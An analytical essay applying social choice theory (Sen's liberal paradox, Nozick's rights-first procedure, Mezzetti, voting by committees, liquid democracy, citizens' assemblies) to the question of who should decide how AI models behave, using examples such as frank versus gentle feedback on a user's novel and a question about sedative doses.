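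Each role calls for different people. Coyne recommends annotators with relevant expertise for a question about the correct dose of a medicine. To find out whether people consider it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words, a developer needs evidence about community standards, which a representative sample can provide. Coyne thinks annotators with authority are needed for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Who won is a factual question, but a refusal to answer it raises issues of democratic legitimacy.

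Annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. A developer who dismisses annotators for disagreeing with its staff can't also claim that they speak for the public. Coyne warns that such a claim may appear to shift responsibility for a harmful answer to the annotators, while the developer keeps most of the control.

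Coyne recommends collecting judgments about different qualities separately, with a suitable group for each. This is sensible, but it divides authority in the way that Dietrich and List studied. Suppose doctors decide whether an answer about a drug is accurate, and a panel of citizens decides whether the chatbot should give the answer if it is accurate. The doctors judge it accurate but think the chatbot shouldn't give even accurate answers of this kind. The citizens think it should give accurate ones but doubt that this one is accurate. Everybody therefore opposes giving the answer, but the two groups' decisions together require it. He acknowledges that using separate groups does not settle how to resolve conflicts between values, and suggests asking which of the three roles suits that question too.

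Citizens' assemblies are one way to find annotators with authority. A developer could select members of the public at random, give them time to hear and discuss evidence, and then ask them to judge answers or write general principles. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body chooses the principles and an AI model applies them to possible answers. This makes public feedback much more practical because the members don't have to judge every answer.

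An assembly represents common opinions better than rare ones. If 1% of users share a taste, a random assembly of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. An individual right belongs to one user, who is even less likely to be included. With a million users, Ana has one chance in 10,000 of being selected, and if she were, she would have one vote in a hundred on how the assistant should treat her. Winning a vote on politics wouldn't give her control over comments on her own novel, although Coyne notes that people who lose under majority rule may have more reason to accept the result if they get other chances to be in the majority.

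In a liquid democracy, Ana can vote on a question herself or pass her vote to somebody she trusts, who can use it or pass it on again. She can usually choose different delegates for different subjects and take her vote back later. An AI developer could similarly let her give feedback about politics herself and leave questions about medicine to her doctor.

Such a system needs rules for circular delegation and inconsistent ballots. If Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ana, nobody casts their three votes. Choosing delegates by subject can also reproduce the climate committee's problem within a single ballot. If Ana leaves proposition a to one expert and a → b to another, both may vote yes on her behalf while she votes no on b, so her ballot contains three judgments that can't all be true.

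Liquid democracy would protect private choices if everyone delegated the vote on each user's comments to that user. Ana would then hold all the votes on her comments, and Ben all the votes on his. But people with nosy preferences have no reason to give up their votes. If 60% of users keep their votes and want Ana to have gentle comments, she is outvoted even if everyone else delegates to her.

Even on style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, Coyne would usually let designers decide rather than Ana, because they have an interest in how their own product sounds and nobody else has the standing to demand a say. This is reasonable for choosing a default, and the three roles he describes are for annotators, not users. But once the developer offers both frank and gentle comments, the designers' interest in the default is hardly a reason to stop Ana from changing it.

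Delegation can make an impossible number of decisions manageable, and a fairly chosen body can give people who disagree with it a reason to accept its decisions. The objection from democratic practice is correct on both points, but neither delegation nor fair selection gives Ana the final say over comments that only she will read. To give her that, the developer has to reserve the choice for her and keep the experts, the assembly and the other users from voting on it.

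## Keeping votes to separate domains

A developer who reserves Ana's comments for Ana copies constitutions, which have long excluded some matters from voting. The third objection in *Abilash Mishra on AI & Social Choice theory* is that ballots leave such matters out because people have legal immunities in them. In the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, a person has an immunity when others lack the power to change that person's legal position. If a constitution protects Ann's choice of wall colour, a vote by her neighbours for a white house doesn't oblige her to paint it white.

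This is a fair description of elections, but it doesn't contradict Sen. He used the pink walls to argue for this kind of immunity, and minimal liberalism requires only that two people each have a very small one. Taking private matters off the ballot is one way to meet that condition. For some preference profile, a rule that does so must still either violate the Pareto condition or fail to give an answer, and the blog post doesn't mention which of these would be acceptable.

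Constitutions also divide up public questions. A town council decides where people may park, and a national parliament decides how large the army should be. This division may lead to better decisions, but a resident who loses the council vote on parking is still outvoted, just as she would be in parliament. Ana has the final say on a matter only if it is reserved to her.

### Rights before votes

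Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He traced the paradox to Sen's idea that a right determines which of two alternatives society ranks higher. On Nozick's view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world. Society then chooses among the alternatives that remain, "if there are any choices left to make!" In his example, he has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, so society's ranking should leave out the alternatives in which he lives in New York.

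Suppose Ana and Ben again choose between frank and gentle comments, and all the assistant's users together must decide whether it will keep a public log of its mistakes. That makes eight possible states. Ana chooses frank comments, which excludes four, and Ben chooses gentle ones, which excludes two more. The two remaining states differ only in whether there is a log, and the users vote on that. Nozick calls rights of this kind "co-possible", because everyone can use theirs at once.

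Nozick allows society to rank all eight states beforehand, as long as it then adopts the highest one that nobody's exercise of a right has excluded. He rejects the opposite order, in which society picks a state and people exercise their rights within it. If society has already picked a state in which Ana gets gentle comments, either her switch does nothing or something has to stop her from using it to change that state. Nozick took this as further support for his book's larger claim that nobody can maintain a favoured pattern of outcomes without constantly interfering in people's lives.

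### When nobody likes the result

Nozick's procedure always produces an outcome, but there may be another that everyone prefers. In the earlier case, Ana and Ben each care twice as much about the other's comments as about their own. Their free choices lead to FG, although both prefer GF. They can't vote for GF because their choices excluded it before the vote.

In *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights*, Mezzetti (1987) accepts that such outcomes are "perfectly possible" under Nozick's scheme. He adds that they don't trouble Nozick much. For Nozick, people must accept an outcome because it came from the right rules, whether or not it is good.

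Sen makes the same observation about free choice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), while arguing that a contract doesn't dissolve the paradox. But he doesn't treat it as a reason to take away Prude's and Lewd's rights. He admits there that his main motive for presenting the theorem was to question whether the Pareto principle should always have priority. So Sen and Nozick might well both leave Ana and Ben at FG. Nozick would do so because rights come first, and Sen because he agrees with Mill that a person's feeling about their own opinion should count for more than the offence somebody else takes at it.

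His direct answer to Nozick concerns a different problem. Nozick's rights guarantee actions and promise nothing about results, yet some liberties are about results. A non-smoker's right not to have smoke blown in her face is one of them, and Sen considers three rules that a legislature could use to protect it:

- People may not smoke if others object.
- People may not smoke in the presence of others.
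- People may not smoke in public places at all, so that nobody has to stay away.

Each rule is stricter than the one before. A legislature that wants to protect non-smokers will move down the list until they can breathe clean air, as some countries have done. The legislature therefore has to judge outcomes before it can decide which actions to permit, so Nozick's first stage depends on the kind of judgement he assigned to the second.

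Dora, whose home address Ben asks for, is in the non-smoker's position. She doesn't use the assistant, so she has no switch to set. The developer could withhold her address only if she has objected, withhold it unless she has consented, or withhold all home addresses. To choose sensibly, we have to ask how often each rule would let addresses reach people who shouldn't have them, and how many harmless requests it would block.

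### Unanimity on public questions only

Mezzetti also worked out conditions under which Nozick's two stages fit together. He writes a social state as x = (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), where x₀ stands for the public features and xᵢ for the private features of person i. He assumes that every combination of features is possible. He also assumes that preferences are separable, which means roughly that Ana's ranking of her own private features doesn't depend on anything else in the state, and that the same is true of her ranking of the public features. Then he imposes two conditions:

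- *Rights.* If at least one person i prefers xᵢ to yᵢ, the rule does not choose y when x is available.
- *Public unanimity.* If x and y have the same private features and everyone prefers x₀ to y₀, the rule does not choose y when x is available.

Individual rights and public unanimity never clash. Suppose each person picks their favourite private features, and let x₀ be a public option that no other option beats unanimously. Rights can't rule out the state that combines these choices, because everyone already has their favourite private features, and public unanimity can't rule it out because no other public option unanimously beats x₀.

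Separable preferences can still be nosy. Ana may care a great deal about Ben's comments, as long as her opinion of them doesn't depend on her own comments. In the example where she and Ben both prefer GF to FG, their agreement is about private features, so Mezzetti's condition doesn't apply to it, and the rule returns FG. The full Pareto condition would reject FG, and Mezzetti confirms that it still conflicts with rights under his assumptions. Limiting votes to public questions therefore avoids Sen's contradiction by giving up the Pareto condition over private matters. If people have no preferences about each other's private features, Mezzetti's two conditions imply the full Pareto condition, so nothing is given up.

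Mezzetti contrasts his approach with Sen's 1976 proposal, under which people can ask society not to count some of their preferences. Mezzetti discounts preferences about other people's private features whether or not the people who hold them agree. He is uneasy that his version doesn't let people waive or trade their rights, and he doubts that rights should prevail over efficiency in every circumstance.

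Separability is also a strong assumption. Suppose the public question is whether the developer may publish users' conversations. Ana wants frank comments if only she will read them and gentle ones if everybody will. She can't sensibly set her switch before she knows the result of the vote, or vote before she knows which comments the developer might publish. If she has to set the switch first, as Nozick's procedure requires, she may choose gentle comments to be safe even though nobody else ends up reading them.

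### A committee for each question

Even with private matters off the ballot, separate votes on the remaining public questions can go wrong. In a method called voting by committees, which Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou analysed in 1991, each proposal has its own list of winning coalitions. A proposal passes if the people who support it form one of the coalitions on its list. Under majority rule among three voters, every group of two or three is a winning coalition. Another proposal could need everyone's support, or only the support of two doctors.

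The same method can reserve matters to individuals as well as divide public questions. If the winning coalitions for "frank comments for Ana" are all the groups that include Ana, she decides that issue alone.

Voters have separable preferences here if whether they want a proposal doesn't depend on which others pass. *Aggregation* explains that for such voters, voting on each proposal separately is the only kind of scheme in which any combination of proposals can win and nobody can gain by voting insincerely. The chapter also notes that this kind of scheme generally isn't Pareto efficient.

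Three voters are enough to show why. Ana, Ben and Cleo receive a weekly report that their assistant writes for all three, and they vote separately on three changes to it. Each of them gains 1 from two of the changes and loses 3 from the other:

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety warnings | −3 | 1 | 1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Footnotes | 1 | −3 | 1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Simpler words | 1 | 1 | −3 | Passes 2–1 |
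| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

All three proposals pass, and everybody ends at −1. If all three failed, everybody would end at 0. Nobody votes dishonestly or makes a mistake, and none of the three voters would do better by changing a vote alone.

The result is a cycle like Sen's. Two of the three readers prefer to simplify the words of the plain report. Two then prefer to add the warnings, and two then prefer to add the footnotes. But all three prefer the plain report to the version with all three changes. A unanimous preference also completes the cycle in Sen's proof, but the other steps there come from individual rights rather than majorities.

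Requiring unanimity for each proposal would have kept the plain report and left everyone at 0. But if each person gained 2 instead of 1 from each change they like, passing all three proposals would give everyone 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and requiring unanimity would block an outcome that is better for them all. The yes and no votes are the same in both cases. A rule that uses only those votes and treats the three voters alike and the three proposals alike has to pass all the proposals or none, so it will get one of the two cases wrong.

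The three could vote on whole packages instead, and they would all prefer the plain report to the report with every change. But three proposals give eight possible packages, and thirty give more than a billion. If the packages come from political parties, voters face Ostrogorski's paradox again.

The problem is easier to solve if the assistant can write a different version for each reader. Ana drops the warnings, Ben drops the footnotes and Cleo keeps the longer words. Each gets the two features they like and a score of 2, which no shared report can give all three. So when a matter can be private, making it private may help more than improving the vote. That won't work for a rule about what the assistant may do to people in general, such as whether it may help somebody write malicious software, because the consequences affect people other than the user.

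### Federations

Federal constitutions divide public questions by territory. The economists Batra and Pattanaik extended Sen's result to such arrangements, with regions in place of individuals.

Sen's result extends to regions under weak assumptions. Suppose two regions share no residents, and each gets its way over one pair of states, but only when all its residents agree. If everyone in one region has Ann's ranking from the proof of Sen's theorem, everyone in the other has Bob's, and any outsiders' rankings stay as they were, then the regions' powers and the Pareto condition remove every state, as before. If somebody lived in both regions, this cycle could not arise, because that person would have to agree with every step in it.

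For example, suppose each of two regions must decide whether to license a local company whose chatbot sends unwanted messages to people in the other region. If a licence lowers taxes in the region that grants it but does more harm in the other, the regions are in the same position as Ana and Ben with their one-sided briefings. Both grant the licence, and everyone ends up worse off than if neither had. Federations often hand such questions to the national legislature, which can stop the messages but also takes the decision away from the regions.

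Regional powers also do not protect the people inside a region. If a developer built a separate version of a model for each country and let each country vote on how its version behaves, a majority in Ana's country would still decide how the assistant comments on her novel.

### Sorting the rules of an AI model

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning*, proposes this kind of separation for AI. It argues that RLHF and its successors, including methods in which another AI model supplies the feedback, tend to turn disputed values into one policy for everybody. Aggregation can help where the public largely agrees, but it can't determine which questions people should be aggregating their views on. Developers should therefore sort a model's rules into three classes before they collect any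 preferences:

| Class | What the rules concern | How to decide them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Public prohibitions | Aggregate people's judgments |
| II | Matters on which reasonable people disagree | Set a default that users can change |
| III | Protection of rights or of vulnerable users | Fix a constraint, with a way to appeal |

A ban on help with bombs would presumably belong in Class I, the choice between frank and gentle comments in Class II, and Dora's address in Class III. The paper also offers a six-step procedure for sorting rules and a checklist of five things developers should disclose.

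This goes further than Mishra's request that developers disclose their voting rules, because it addresses which questions should be put to a vote at all. It also rejects his assumption that every question gets one shared answer. But the classes don't remove the conflicts described above. Several Class I rules can each win a majority and together leave everyone worse off, as with the three changes to the report. Two users who set their own defaults in Class II can end up with FG when both would prefer GF. The *Position* paper describes the impossibility theorems as marking a boundary instead of supplying a solution. This is about right, though developers would still have to decide what to give up on each side of that boundary.

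The difference between Class II and Class III resembles a distinction between active and passive rights that Pattanaik and Xu take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. An active right lets its holder do something, such as criticise the government. A passive right, such as the right not to be arrested without a warrant, only protects its holder from what others might do. Ana's control of her own settings is an active right, while Dora's protection is a passive one that she has even if she doesn't use the assistant or know about it.

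AI companies already publish rules about who may change what, and these sort decisions mainly by rank. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. It labels its rules with levels of authority to show who may override them. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is similar. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust the model's behaviour within them, and users adjust it within what businesses allow. The constitution relies more on the model's judgement than the Model Spec does and has a short list of absolute prohibitions. It also lets businesses limit what the model does for users but forbids them to turn it against users.

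Under either system, Ana can often ask for blunt comments and get them. But a business that runs a writing site for schoolchildren could rule them out, and the AI company could rewrite the whole document. She has something closer to a permission than to an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because others keep the power to take it away.

### Shared values first, rights second

Korinek and Balwit propose a different order, starting with shared values and falling back on rights where those values give no answer. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* reports that their chapter, *Aligned with Whom?* (2024), distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals. They accept that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete ranking of society's goals. A partial ranking may still be possible, because people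 broadly agree on some things, such as avoiding loss of life and harmful discrimination.

Nozick lets people exercise their rights before society chooses, whereas Korinek and Balwit turn to rights only when shared values don't settle the choice. The order can change the outcome. In the earlier case, FG is worth 1 to each of Ana and Ben and GF is worth 2. If a developer counted every unanimous preference as a shared value, their preference for GF would remove FG. Rights would then decide among the other three states. Both rights would remove GF, because Ana prefers FF and Ben prefers GG, leaving only FF and GG. In FF, Ana gains 3 and Ben gains nothing. He has to put up with frank comments because switching only his own to gentle would produce FG, which the shared preference has already removed. In GG, Ben gains 3, while Ana gains nothing and has to put up with gentle comments for the same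 reason.

| Procedure | Possible results | Gains (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Rights first | FG | 1, 1 |
| Unanimous preferences first | FF or GG | 3, 0 or 0, 3 |

Neither order leads to GF, which both of them prefer to FG. Korinek and Balwit's examples of shared values are far more important than an interest in how an assistant talks to somebody else, so a developer who followed those examples would be unlikely to produce this result. But the developer would need some way to tell an important shared value from a preference that people merely happen to share, and the procedure doesn't provide one.

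### Who draws the boundary

Suppose Ana asks the assistant how much of a sedative she can take, how soon she can take more, and at what point it becomes dangerous. She writes that it is for her own use.

Her request arguably fits all three classes in the *Position* paper. People who fear that others will use the answer to poison someone may want a public prohibition. People who think adults may take risks with their own bodies will want a setting that Ana can change. Others will want a fixed safeguard, because the person asking may be fifteen or in despair. Class III covers both rights and vulnerable users, but a rule that protects a vulnerable user might do so by denying Ana information she thinks she has a right to.

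A shared wish to avoid loss of life doesn't settle the matter either. Those who want the assistant to refuse think its answer will help some people take an overdose. Those who want it to answer think that people who don't know the limit are more likely to exceed it by accident, and that people it turns away may consult a worse source. This is a disagreement about facts, so evidence about what people do after a refusal could narrow it.

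Even if everyone agreed that the choice was Ana's, it would still be unclear what she was entitled to. Pattanaik and Xu, again following Feinberg, separate negative rights, which require others not to do certain things, from positive rights, which require them to do something. A negative right to learn about doses would forbid others from punishing Ana for asking or blocking her access to a medical textbook, but it wouldn't oblige a company's model to answer. A positive right would oblige it to answer, just as some citizens' right to certain information obliges the state to supply it on request. Removing the question from the ballot could therefore leave Ana free to ask and the developer free to refuse.

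Very different people may also ask the same question. Suppose one asker in a thousand would use the answer to harm themselves. If the assistant can't tell who that is, it must either refuse 999 people who have ordinary reasons for asking or answer the one who is in danger. Asking for proof of age would intrude on everyone's privacy, and sending the question to a pharmacist would take time. It would help somewhat to give everyone the instructions printed on the packet and keep the safeguards for the more dangerous details. People would then disagree about less of the answer, though probably just as strongly.

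Voting on where the boundary should lie brings back the problems it was meant to avoid. Suppose people divide into three equal groups. One trusts the public to decide, and if the public can't, would leave the choice to each user. Another wants users to decide and would accept a fixed safeguard more readily than other people's votes. The remaining group wants a fixed safeguard and regards user choice as the worst option:

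| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Public vote | User choice | Fixed safeguard |
| One third | User choice | Fixed safeguard | Public vote |
| One third | Fixed safeguard | Public vote | User choice |

Two-thirds of voters prefer a public vote to user choice, two-thirds prefer user choice to a fixed safeguard, and two-thirds prefer a fixed safeguard to a public vote. Majority voting can't assign the request to one of these classes, because each class loses to another.

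Ana would be no better off with a clear majority. If 70% of people want the assistant to refuse her, they can first vote to make the matter public and then vote for a refusal. Keeping votes out of private matters protects her little if the same majority decides which matters are private. Constitutions often require more than a simple majority to change a protected right, but this group would meet even a two-thirds requirement. Nozick's procedure doesn't help because it starts with a list of rights, and people disagree about whether this request belongs on the list.

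The *Position* paper treats the decision as institutional and would require the system's designer to state who has the authority to classify each rule. This modest requirement is useful because Ana could at least find out whether a legislature, a panel of doctors or the company's lawyers had refused her, and a company worried mainly about lawsuits couldn't easily present its refusal as the will of the public. But naming the body that decided doesn't give it a good claim to decide. An appeal may also take weeks, and by then Ana will have taken the sedative or gone without it, so winning would help the next person who asks rather than her.
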